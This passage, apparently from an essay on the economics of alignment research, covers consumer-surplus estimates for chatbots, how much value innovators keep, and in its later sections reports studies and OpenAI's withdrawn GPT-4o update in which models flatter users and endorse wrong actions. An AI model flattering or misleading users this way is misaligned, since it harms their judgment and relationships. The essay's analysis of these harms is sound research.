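Based on their correlations, Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general advances in capability. They argue that if a safety score rises whenever models get larger, scaling will probably solve the problem, and researchers should turn to flaws that will persist or get worse. They also warn that grant applicants have an incentive to describe capability research as safety research.

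On this definition, research with large product gains tends not to count. People prefer capable assistants, so work that makes an assistant more useful usually raises capability scores too. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that preference tuning with the best mixture of data raised a one-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score from 42.1 to 44.9. It also raised the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 40.6 to 42.2.

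Olmo 3's developers used preference tuning, a technique that grew out of alignment research, mainly to make the model more capable. They took the preferred answers from a strong model and the rejected answers from a very weak one, and no human judged either. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this raised a coding score from 75.8 to 81.9 but a safety score only from 64.8 to 65.3.

Suppose RLHF is worth $900 million to users and research on jailbreaks is worth $100 million. The co-benefit of safety research is $1 billion if both count as safety research, and $100 million if only separable goals count. Users have the same products and the research cost the same in either case, so the $900 million difference comes only from the definition. The narrower definition is based on a limited finding, that scores on certain tests rose with capability among the models of 2024. Adopting that definition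 doesn't establish whether larger models would have given users the $900 million anyway.

Some co-benefit remains even on the narrow definition. Customers benefit from an agent that ignores hidden instructions and from a model that reports its confidence accurately, and neither behavior has improved reliably with scale.

What counts as safety research under this definition also changes over time. Ren and colleagues say that if developers widely adopt a robustness technique and robustness then starts to rise with capability, researchers can move on to other problems. This is sensible advice about what to fund next, but it would be a perverse way to credit past research, because a safety method that worked so well that every developer built it into every model would no longer count as safety research.

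## How much of the value reaches users

If RLHF makes chatbots worth $900 million more to their users, the companies selling the chatbots might collect nearly all of that or almost none. A profitable product can leave most of its value with its buyers, so calling the improvement commercial doesn't show how much of the value users keep.

Suppose three people value a chatbot at $100, $40 and $25 a month. The company charges each of them $20 and spends $5 on computing to serve each one. It also spends $30 a month on research and training, however many customers it has.

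- Revenue is what customers pay: 3 × $20 = $60.
- Producer surplus is revenue minus the cost of serving those customers: $60 − $15 = $45.
- Profit also subtracts the fixed costs: $45 − $30 = $15.
- Consumer surplus is what the chatbot is worth to its users minus what they pay: $80 + $20 + $5 = $105.

The company makes money, and users still get $105 of the $150 in combined surplus. Suppose alignment research makes the chatbot worth $10 a month more to each of the three users. The improvement is equally commercial whether or not rivals also make it, but that affects who gains. If every rival makes the same improvement, competition may hold the price at $20, and users gain the whole $30 a month. If only this company has it, the company can raise its price to $30, keep all three customers and take the whole gain.

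### What it would take to give up chatbots

Sales figures miss much of what people gain from chatbots, because about three-quarters of American users have no paid subscription. To measure this gain, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, all of whom had used generative AI at least once or twice. Each person got one take-it-or-leave-it offer of money to give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning. A computer picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

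Willingness to accept is the smallest payment a person would take to give something up. Economists prefer it to willingness to pay when people already have the thing, although people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. It also accounts for the price, because someone who gives up a $20 subscription saves $20, so the payment they ask for reflects only their surplus.

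One answer shows only whether a person's figure is above or below the offer, but many answers to different offers trace out a curve. The researchers fitted

probability of accepting $p = σ(α + β log p)

where σ is the same function that turns a difference in reward scores into a probability. The median is the offer that half of users would accept. To get the mean, one adds up the share of users who would refuse each successive dollar, stopping at $500. The annual total is then

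consumer surplus = mean willingness to accept × number of users × 12

For March 2026 that is $124.50 × 115.3 million × 12, or $172 billion.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

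The total rose by $56 billion. If the number of users had stayed at its 2025 level, the higher valuations would have added $31 billion. If valuations had not changed, the new users would have added $19 billion. The remaining $5 billion or so comes from the two increases together.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates the estimate, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. All the growth since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly. AI models improved a good deal in those months, so better models don't automatically produce higher valuations. The newest users may care less about chatbots than the early ones did.

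### How firm the estimate is

Nobody in either survey had to give anything up, and people often state higher values when no money changes hands. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this may have affected their results, but argue that any such bias was probably similar in both surveys, which would make the estimated growth in value more reliable than the estimated level.

The mean for March 2026 is eleven times the median, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. The published mean and median are enough to reconstruct the fitted curve. The share of users who would refuse an offer of $p is

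1 / (1 + (p / 11.48)^β)

and β has to be about 0.41 to give a mean of $124.50.

| Monthly offer | Users who would refuse it, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $500 | 18% |

On this curve, more than a quarter of users would give up all chatbots for a month in exchange for $1. The 29% who would refuse $100 to do so account for over 90% of the consumer surplus.

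The mean also depends heavily on where the curve is cut off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their $500 limit conservative, since some people would demand more. But when β is below 1, the curve falls so slowly that, without a cutoff, the mean would grow without bound. Stopping at $200 would give a mean of about $64 and an annual total of about $90 billion. Extending the same curve to $1,000 would give a mean of about $200 and an annual total of about $280 billion.

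The fitted curve may also be too high at the top. In March 2026, only 12% of people refused $500, compared with 18% on the curve. Some of them may have been objecting to the question or doubting that anyone would really pay, so their answers may not reflect a valuation above $500 a month. The $172 billion figure suggests only that the surplus is probably in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

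The estimate is too low for several reasons. It excludes users aged 65 and over, and respondents may not have thought of the AI built into search engines and customer service. Losing chatbots for a year may also be more than twelve times as bad as losing them for a month. Nearly half of the respondents use AI at work, and their answers may include how much harder their jobs would be without it, but not what their employers would lose. The estimate also leaves out producer surplus.

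The total also leaves out harms to users and to other people, which would lower it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention digital addiction and the loss of expertise. A person may demand a large payment to give up something that is bad for them.

### What sellers and innovators keep

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate with $14.2 billion to show that users receive most of the value. They describe this figure as the global consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025, excluding business customers. But the figure they cite is a July 2025 forecast by Gartner (2025), a market research company, of that year's worldwide spending on generative AI models, including spending by organisations. A year later, Gartner (2026) put the 2025 figure at about $13.0 billion and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026.

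The comparison still holds after the correction. Even $28.3 billion in worldwide revenue is less than a sixth of the $183 billion surplus for users in the United States alone. Sellers' surplus must be smaller than their revenue, because serving users costs money.

The comparison is less certain to hold with a lower estimate of the surplus. If every user valued chatbots at the median of $11.48 a month, the annual total would be only $15.9 billion. That isn't a proper estimate, since it ignores everyone who values chatbots more highly, but it shows that the comparison favors users so strongly only because a minority have very high valuations.

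Innovators have usually kept little of the value they create, which is a more general reason to expect users to benefit. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarizes a study by the economist William Nordhaus of American businesses outside farming since the Second World War. He looked at profits above the normal return on investment and risk. Using a model, he estimated that innovators keep 7% of the new value in the first year, and that their extra profits then shrink by 20% a year as patents expire, rivals copy the idea and better products appear. By his estimate, they keep about 2.2% of an innovation's total value over its life.

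A simplified version of the calculation shows how 7% becomes 2.2%. Suppose an innovation creates $1 of value every year for ever. The innovator gets 7 cents in the first year, 5.6 cents in the second and less than a cent after ten years, while the rest of society goes on benefiting. If a is the initial share, λ is the rate at which it shrinks and ρ is the rate at which future money is discounted, the innovator's share of the total is

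[a / (ρ + λ)] ÷ [1 / ρ] = aρ / (ρ + λ)

With a discount rate of 9%, this is 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or 2.2%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Nordhaus in support of their result, but they compare sellers' revenue with users' surplus, whereas Nordhaus compared innovators' extra profits with all the value their innovations created. Most revenue covers ordinary costs, so a company could have large sales and still keep very little of the value its inventions created.

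Nordhaus's figure is also an average over the whole economy. The NBER summary contrasts drug companies, which can secure a large part of the gains through patents, with weather forecasting, where anyone can use new knowledge. Alignment methods have so far been closer to weather forecasting. OpenAI's main rivals had adopted RLHF by the year after the InstructGPT paper. A company that keeps a new method secret would capture more of the gains, at least until its rivals work it out.

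There are good reasons to think that users get most of the value of AI products, and that the developer of a new alignment method keeps only a small part of the value the method adds. Whether companies therefore do too little alignment research depends on what else they gain from it.

### Any chatbot, or a better one

The $172 billion is the value of having chatbots at all. Alignment research is responsible for at most part of that, and the survey gives no indication of how large a part. Someone who refuses $100 is comparing a month with chatbots to a month without any. The right comparison for a particular piece of research is between the product that came out of it and the best product the person would otherwise have used. If v₁ and p₁ are the value and price of the improved chatbot, and v₀ and p₀ those of the alternative, the user gains

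(v₁ − p₁) − (v₀ − p₀)

Suppose a user values the improved chatbot at $150 a month and the alternative at $145, and each costs $20 a month. Her surplus from the improved chatbot is $130, but the improvement is worth only $5 to her. If the seller raises the price of the improved version to $24, she gains $1 from the improvement and the seller gets the other $4.

In the survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People who used more tools didn't have significantly higher valuations either, once the researchers adjusted for how often they used AI and what for. This suggests that differences between products are often small, and that losing one chatbot wouldn't matter much to a typical user who could switch to another. But all of these products have had a great deal of alignment training, so comparing them can't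 show what any of them would be worth without it.

Comparing chatbots with and without one ingredient can measure the value of a specific improvement over a specific alternative, but it can't divide the total value among the ingredients. Without alignment training, a model that answers a request for a story with three more requests for stories would have few users, so RLHF could be credited with most of the $172 billion. But a chatbot without pretraining would have no users either, so the same method credits pretraining with the full $172 billion. Together, the two amounts are almost twice the value of the product.

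Even an improvement worth only $1 a month to each of the 115.3 million US users adds up to $1.4 billion a year.

### What people would pay for the difference

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to putting a price on preference training. In 2023, people around the world rated chatbot answers for an earlier project. The researchers used those ratings to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with DPO. Two years later, 530 of the raters came back and talked to four versions of the model without knowing which was which. They stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, from $0 to $10.

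| Version | Average bid compared with Meta's own version |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings | $0.33 higher |
| Trained to suit each individual | $0.43 higher |
| Given a description of the user in the prompt | $0.22 lower |

Some people in the last group talked to a larger Llama model, which made little difference.

An extra 33 cents a week is $17 a year. If every US user valued the training that highly, it would be worth $2.0 billion a year, or about 1% of the $172 billion. The total would match the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley's package sets aside for AI safety and governance in about five years. This calculation doesn't include discounting or the chance that companies would have done the same training anyway.

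This calculation only indicates a possible scale. The bids were hypothetical, the participants came from 52 countries, and the model was far from the best available. More importantly, Meta had already given its version preference training, so 33 cents is the value of a second round. The first round could have been worth much more to users.

The figure of 33 cents may also be too high. The newly trained models wrote longer answers, and when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, much of the advantage in ratings and rankings disappeared, especially for the version trained on everyone's ratings. The new training also made the models more sycophantic, which people rated more highly even though it may not be good for them in the long run.

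Other studies estimate how much people would pay for accuracy, which is closer to what work on hallucination provides. In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in price and other features, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each feature is worth to them. *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (2025) reports one with 957 patients at a hospital in the Chinese province of Hebei in the months after ChatGPT's release. Raising accuracy from 60% to 100% increased a chatbot's appeal by 0.940 on the model's scale, and each extra yuan per month lowered it by 0.095. The increase in accuracy was therefore worth 0.940/0.095, or about 9.9 yuan ($1.40) a month.

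More than half of that, 5.9 yuan, came from the step from 60% to 70%. Going from 70% to 90% added less than 1 yuan, and going from 90% to 100% added 3.2. The margins of error are wide, so this uneven pattern may be due to chance. But $1.40 a month is a small price for a medical chatbot that is never wrong, compared with one that is wrong 40% of the time. The women would have paid about as much for answers that were very easy to understand. They were choosing among hypothetical chatbots at a time when few people had used a good one, and $1.40 is a larger share of income in Hebei than in the United States.

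Accuracy also matters to people choosing AI tools for education. *Choosing the Future of Learning*, an April 2026 conference paper, reports that accuracy was one of the two most influential of nine features among 1,705 respondents. The other was social pressure, meaning what people around them thought they should use. In *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, Benedetti and Blasco (2026) registered a similar experiment with 2,310 students in six European countries, in which subscription plans differ in accuracy, privacy and price. The registration lists no results, but the experiment could show how much accuracy is worth to people who have grown used to chatbots.

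In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool themselves, and won 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule it is best to bid exactly what the chance is worth, because a lower bid risks missing a good price and a higher one risks paying too much.

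| Errors seen | Average bid | Expected prize if the tool keeps failing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The expected prize falls by 20 cents from the top row to the bottom, but the average bid falls by only 6 cents. The gap may be partly due to participants doubting their own skill, since they had to write the instructions for the tool. But even if they expected half of their instructions to fail for that reason, their bids should have dropped by 10 cents. Participants had seen a summary of the tool's error rate, which users of a real chatbot rarely get. If people respond this weakly to errors they know about, they will probably pay less for a more reliable product than it saves them.

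The missing experiment, which would compare two copies of one current model with and without alignment training, could also estimate the training's value in money. Researchers would tell people how often each copy makes mistakes and offer them real money to use the worse one for a month. The average payment people demanded would be a direct estimate of what the training is worth to users, but it would leave out effects on everyone else.

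Market data could provide another estimate. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies what businesses and developers use through Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Models with publicly available weights cost 90% less than closed models that scored the same on tests of intelligence. Some customers therefore pay about ten times as much for something those tests don't measure, which may be reliability, resistance to attack, speed, customer support or a familiar brand. With data on enough models, one could estimate how much more customers pay for a lower hallucination rate among models that are otherwise alike. That estimate would cover only the reliability that buyers notice, so it would miss the benefit to users of avoiding errors they would never have noticed.

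## When what users prefer is bad for them

The $183 billion estimate and the bids for better chatbots are both based on what people choose, or say they would choose. Consumer surplus measures welfare only if people choose what is good for them. Suppose Dana has quarrelled with a friend and asks a chatbot whether she was in the wrong. She was, but the chatbot tells her she did the right thing. She likes the answer, keeps her subscription and never apologises. If she would demand $50 to go without the chatbot for a month, that would count as $50 of surplus in a survey, whatever happens to the friendship.

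Philosophers commonly distinguish three views of what makes a life go well, and these views have different implications for Dana's case. On the preference-satisfaction view, people are better off when they get what they want. Dana wants the chatbot, so it seems to be good for her, but she also wanted to know whether she was in the wrong, and she mistakenly thinks she now does. Because of problems like this, many defenders of the view count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed. An informed Dana might pay nothing for the chatbot's answer.

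Hedonists think that only pleasure and suffering matter in the end. The answer cheers Dana up, and on their view a false belief does her no harm in itself. They would say the chatbot was bad for her if she loses the friend and is lonely for a year, but good for her if she never misses the friend.

On an objective-list view, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and these usually include knowledge and friendship. A user is therefore worse off in one respect as soon as a chatbot misleads her, even if she stays happy. Pleasure may also be on the list, so a little comfort could still outweigh the harm of being wrong about something minor.

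Much of what alignment research gives users is good for them on all three views. For example, all three count it as a benefit when a patient gets the right dose of a medicine or an AI agent doesn't delete the wrong files. The choice of view matters most when people enjoy being misled, so sycophancy is the hard case for anyone who wants to count product improvements as a welfare benefit.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

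In 2023, Sharma and colleagues published early evidence that preference training encourages sycophancy. They found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities. A reward model trained to predict such choices will learn to score agreement higher.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how training changes a model's answers. Under the formula behind DPO, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time.

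- Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 52.5% of the time, so the reward model scores agreement 0.1 higher.
- With β at 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148.
- The odds go from 1 to 4 against agreement to 37 to 1 in favor, so the model now agrees 97% of the time.

Apart from β, these numbers are hypothetical, and real training only approximates the ideal result. But the example illustrates how a preference too slight to notice in any one rater can dominate a model's behavior. In general, training increases agreement when the average of e^(r/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. Because the exponential weights high scores so heavily, a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

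Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They also had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favored agreement. It reduced sycophancy on the others, so the same kind of training can also make a model more willing to correct people.

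Raters may favor agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do when they press the thumbs-up button.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started using those buttons as an extra reward signal for GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy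 in GPT‑4o*.

The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since said that it will block a launch over problems like this even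 when user tests look good.

An economist might value an update much as those user tests did, by letting people try two versions and recording which they prefer and how much they use each. The tests favored a version that the company withdrew within days. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison 2025). That fits the informed version of the preference view, since people liked the model at first and might have liked it less once they understood what it was doing. But the flattery was already a big news story, so the withdrawal doesn't show that ordinary users had begun to leave.

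### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this behavior was and how it affected people. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In one case, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

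Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. One also varied whether the reply sounded human or mechanical, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a dispute of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales.

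| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

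Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had seen non-sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen sycophantic advice. People trusted the sycophantic replies more and often described them as objective or fair. They rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but neither that belief nor a mechanical tone reduced the advice's influence on their judgment.

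Sycophancy therefore both raised the ratings and did harm. A company that trained on these ratings would have made its model more sycophantic, and an economist who used them to value the product would have recorded an improvement. The 33 cents a week that people in the PRISM-X study bid for extra preference training may include a premium for sycophancy.

The size of the harm is less certain. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore exist because disapproving replies made people more contrite. In the live chats, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also set up the models to be sycophantic or not, so the experiments measure the effects of sycophancy but not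 how much of it comes from preference training.

### Three weeks of agreement

A follow-up by an overlapping group, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), added the missing neutral condition by using a second call to the model to remove any validation from the answers. In a study of 1,099 people with conflicts to discuss, one conversation with the sycophantic version didn't leave them more inclined to blame the other person, or less able to see the other side, than one with the neutral version did. These outcomes differ slightly from willingness to apologise, but the result is a reason to treat the larger effects in the table with caution.

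Their main study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and others used no AI in the study. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People felt better after talking to the sycophantic version and found it more helpful, but over the three weeks their emotional well-being was no different from that of people who used the other versions. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though they spent as much time with other people. They seem to have been less satisfied because they compared other people with the AI. The neutral group felt more understood by others than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but in the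 sycophantic group that gap was only 0.13.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three versions without labels and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

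A hedonist would find little to worry about here, because the conversations were pleasant and well-being didn't fall. Someone who thinks good relationships matter in themselves would see a small loss. On the preference view, the 54.6% counts in favor of the sycophantic version, although people chose after three brief conversations, without knowing any longer-term effects. Three weeks is a short time, and both the harm and the pleasure could fade or grow.

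### Products that people wish nobody had

Consumer surplus can also mislead when people fully understand a product. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studies products that people use mainly because it is unpleasant to be left out. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the paper's experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. Students valued four weeks of TikTok at $55 on average when everyone else kept using it. But the same users would pay an average of $24 to have it switched off for the whole campus, themselves included.

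The two figures have different starting points. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, and being the only one without it is worth −$79 (−$24 − $55). People answering a standard survey compare −$24 with −$79, so the survey records a surplus of $55 for a product that makes its users worse off. The students' most common explanation was fear of missing out.

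Brynjolfsson and colleagues used their standard question to ask people about giving up chatbots for money while others kept using them. A student who refuses $100 may find chatbots that useful, or may fear falling behind classmates who still use them. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask how much people would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone around them to stop.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, come close to this for schoolwork. They asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription worth $60, using a method that made it in the parents' interest to answer honestly. Parents bid $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of other teenagers in their state who used AI, so bids rose by more than 60% as that share went from 20% to 80%. Some parents also read about a field experiment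 in which students who had unrestricted access to GPT later did nearly 20% worse on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. Reading this made parents more pessimistic about AI's effects on learning but barely changed their bids. However, 57% of them said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

In further experiments, telling parents about higher use didn't reduce support for a ban or significantly raise their opinion of the product, which suggests that these parents hadn't just learned from other people's choices that AI is useful. Some parents do seem to be caught in a trap. The study doesn't establish that AI in schools has negative value overall, because the researchers didn't ask how much parents would pay for a ban, and most of those who hadn't read the warning didn't want one. Parents' wishes for their children may also differ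 from what the children want, and homework is only one use of a chatbot.

In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) find that stigma suppresses demand for romantic AI companions, and that consumer surplus becomes positive once they correct for it. They call this the mirror image of the social media trap. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* presents a mathematical model in which chatbots draw people away from human forums such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. A forum is less useful with fewer people on it, and in some cases all users end up worse off than if generative AI didn't exist. The model shows that this can happen under its assumptions, but not how likely it is.

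The value of an improvement from alignment research depends a lot on whether it still helps people when everyone has it. If a better homework assistant raises every student's marks equally, and universities look only at rank, each family would pay for the improvement but the class as a whole might gain nothing. A correct answer about a medicine, however, is worth just as much to a patient when other patients get correct answers too. Greater accuracy and reliability will often keep their value in this way, so traps are a stronger reason to doubt the total value of chatbots than to doubt the value of making them more truthful.

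### Who should answer for sycophancy

A defender of alignment research can reply that reducing sycophancy is itself alignment research. On this view, the harm comes from one crude method that treats a rater's approval as the user's interest. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the Sydney example, a penalty of 0.1 cancels the reward for agreement, and the model goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. They prove that the right penalty gives the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, so it should preserve as much as possible of RLHF's improvements.

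They haven't tried this in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose among several answers. The penalty also depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief. A model might also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Even a perfect penalty would only stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start.

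The reply is a reasonable defence of the field, but the harm still counts in the total. Suppose preference training gives a user $10 a month in value through clearer answers, but does the same user $3 a month in harm through flattery. If later research removes the flattery, the first piece of research should get credit for $7 and the second for $3, for a total of $10. Crediting preference training with the full $10 and then adding $3 for the correction counts the same $3 twice.

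The correction may also earn companies very little. Users in these experiments rated sycophantic answers higher and were more willing to come back for them, so removing the flattery could make a company's product less appealing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone probably won't solve the problem, and they recommend that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release. OpenAI acted quickly in April 2025, but its model had been flattering enough to make the news. Milder flattery that nobody complains about is less likely to hurt a company.

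Published research suggests a similar lack of interest. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from five leading AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% dealt with high-stakes problems of products in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. The figure for six leading universities was also low, at 6%, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. The sample leaves out findings that companies keep private, and it ends just before the GPT-4o episode.

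*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a registered experiment, could show whether better-informed buyers would favour less sycophantic products. It compares people's ratings of right and wrong answers that agree or disagree with them, before and after they learn the truth, and measures their willingness to pay. If ratings of flattering wrong answers fall sharply once people know the truth, people mostly want flattery because they don't recognise it, and independent tests of sycophancy could help less sycophantic products compete. If ratings hardly change, people want the flattery itself, and better information won't do much to lower demand for it.

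### Training for aspirations

Some researchers would stop training models to win approval. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward something else when they rate answers. They propose training for competence instead, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Models could still adapt to different cultures and values within those limits. Competence would mean producing good results, so a developer would judge advice on starting a business by whether the business survives, and advice to Dana by whether she and her friend make up.

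A model judged by results might learn that exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to take it, and so lie to them for their own good. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a limit on what a model may do, instead of one benefit to weigh against others. A model may choose its emphasis and timing, as a tactful doctor would, but may not state what it represents as false. This would rule out some lies that a hedonist would approve of.

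Kazeev and Phan also consider the objection that a company that puts accuracy ahead of approval may lose its customers to one that doesn't, because users choose products that please them, as they did with social media. They answer that a method can win in the rating process and still produce a worse product, and they note that the companies using RLHF themselves treat sycophancy as a defect. The GPT-4o withdrawal supports that point. They add that market conditions may not last, because the harms of flattery, such as lost trust, could eventually change what people demand.

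That second answer is speculative, and neither the three-week trial nor the choice experiment found that users came to reject flattery. Kazeev and Phan accept some commercial limits. They expect people to stop using an assistant that scolds them for requesting a sales pitch, so they would have their model write the pitch but refuse to invent a customer's testimonial. They want developers to hold AI to a higher standard of honesty than that of the society around it, and to raise that standard as institutions allow.

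## The argument that markets already pay for this research

Removing mild flattery may lose a company customers, but most other product gains from alignment research win them. People will pay for a model that follows instructions, invents fewer facts and ignores commands hidden in an email. That suggests an argument for leaving these gains out when deciding whether to fund the research:

1. Companies profit when alignment research improves their products.
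2. So they will fund such research adequately.
3. Outside funders have no extra reason to pay for a benefit that companies would supply adequately anyway.
4. So product spillovers don't count in favour of funding alignment research.

The first step is true of improvements that customers notice, which make up most of what companies advertise. The next two are harder to defend, partly because "adequately" has to mean more than paying for some research. A reasonable standard is that companies keep paying until another dollar would do as much good elsewhere.

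### Research that rivals can copy

Bakeries usually bake about as much bread as people want to buy, but research is different because it produces information, which is expensive to discover and almost free to copy. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons to expect private companies to do too little research. First, research is risky, and nobody will insure it, because an insured researcher has less reason to succeed. Second, whoever pays for a discovery can keep only part of its value, which is the problem of appropriability. Third, one discovery can serve any number of users at no extra cost, so any price above zero stops some people from using it.

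A hypothetical example based on Arrow's model illustrates the last two. Suppose many companies sell AI answers that cost 60 cents each to produce, and competition keeps the price at 60 cents. At a price of p cents, users buy (100 − p) million answers, so they buy 40 million. Someone then finds a training method that lets a much smaller model produce these answers for 10 cents each.

- If every company can use the method for free, the price falls to 10 cents and users gain $32.5 million. The inventor gets nothing.
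- If the inventor can charge every company a royalty, the most profitable one is 45 cents an answer. The price falls only to 55 cents, the inventor earns $20.25 million, and users gain about $2.1 million.
- If a single company has the whole market and finds the method itself, its profit rises by $16.25 million. It has less to gain than the inventor with a royalty because it was already making $4 million.

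If the research costs $25 million, it is worth doing, but nobody in the example would pay for it. The problem is less severe for smaller improvements. If the method had cut costs only to 50 cents, the inventor could have charged a royalty of 10 cents and kept all of society's gain at that price. Arrow therefore suggests that markets are biased against major inventions in particular.

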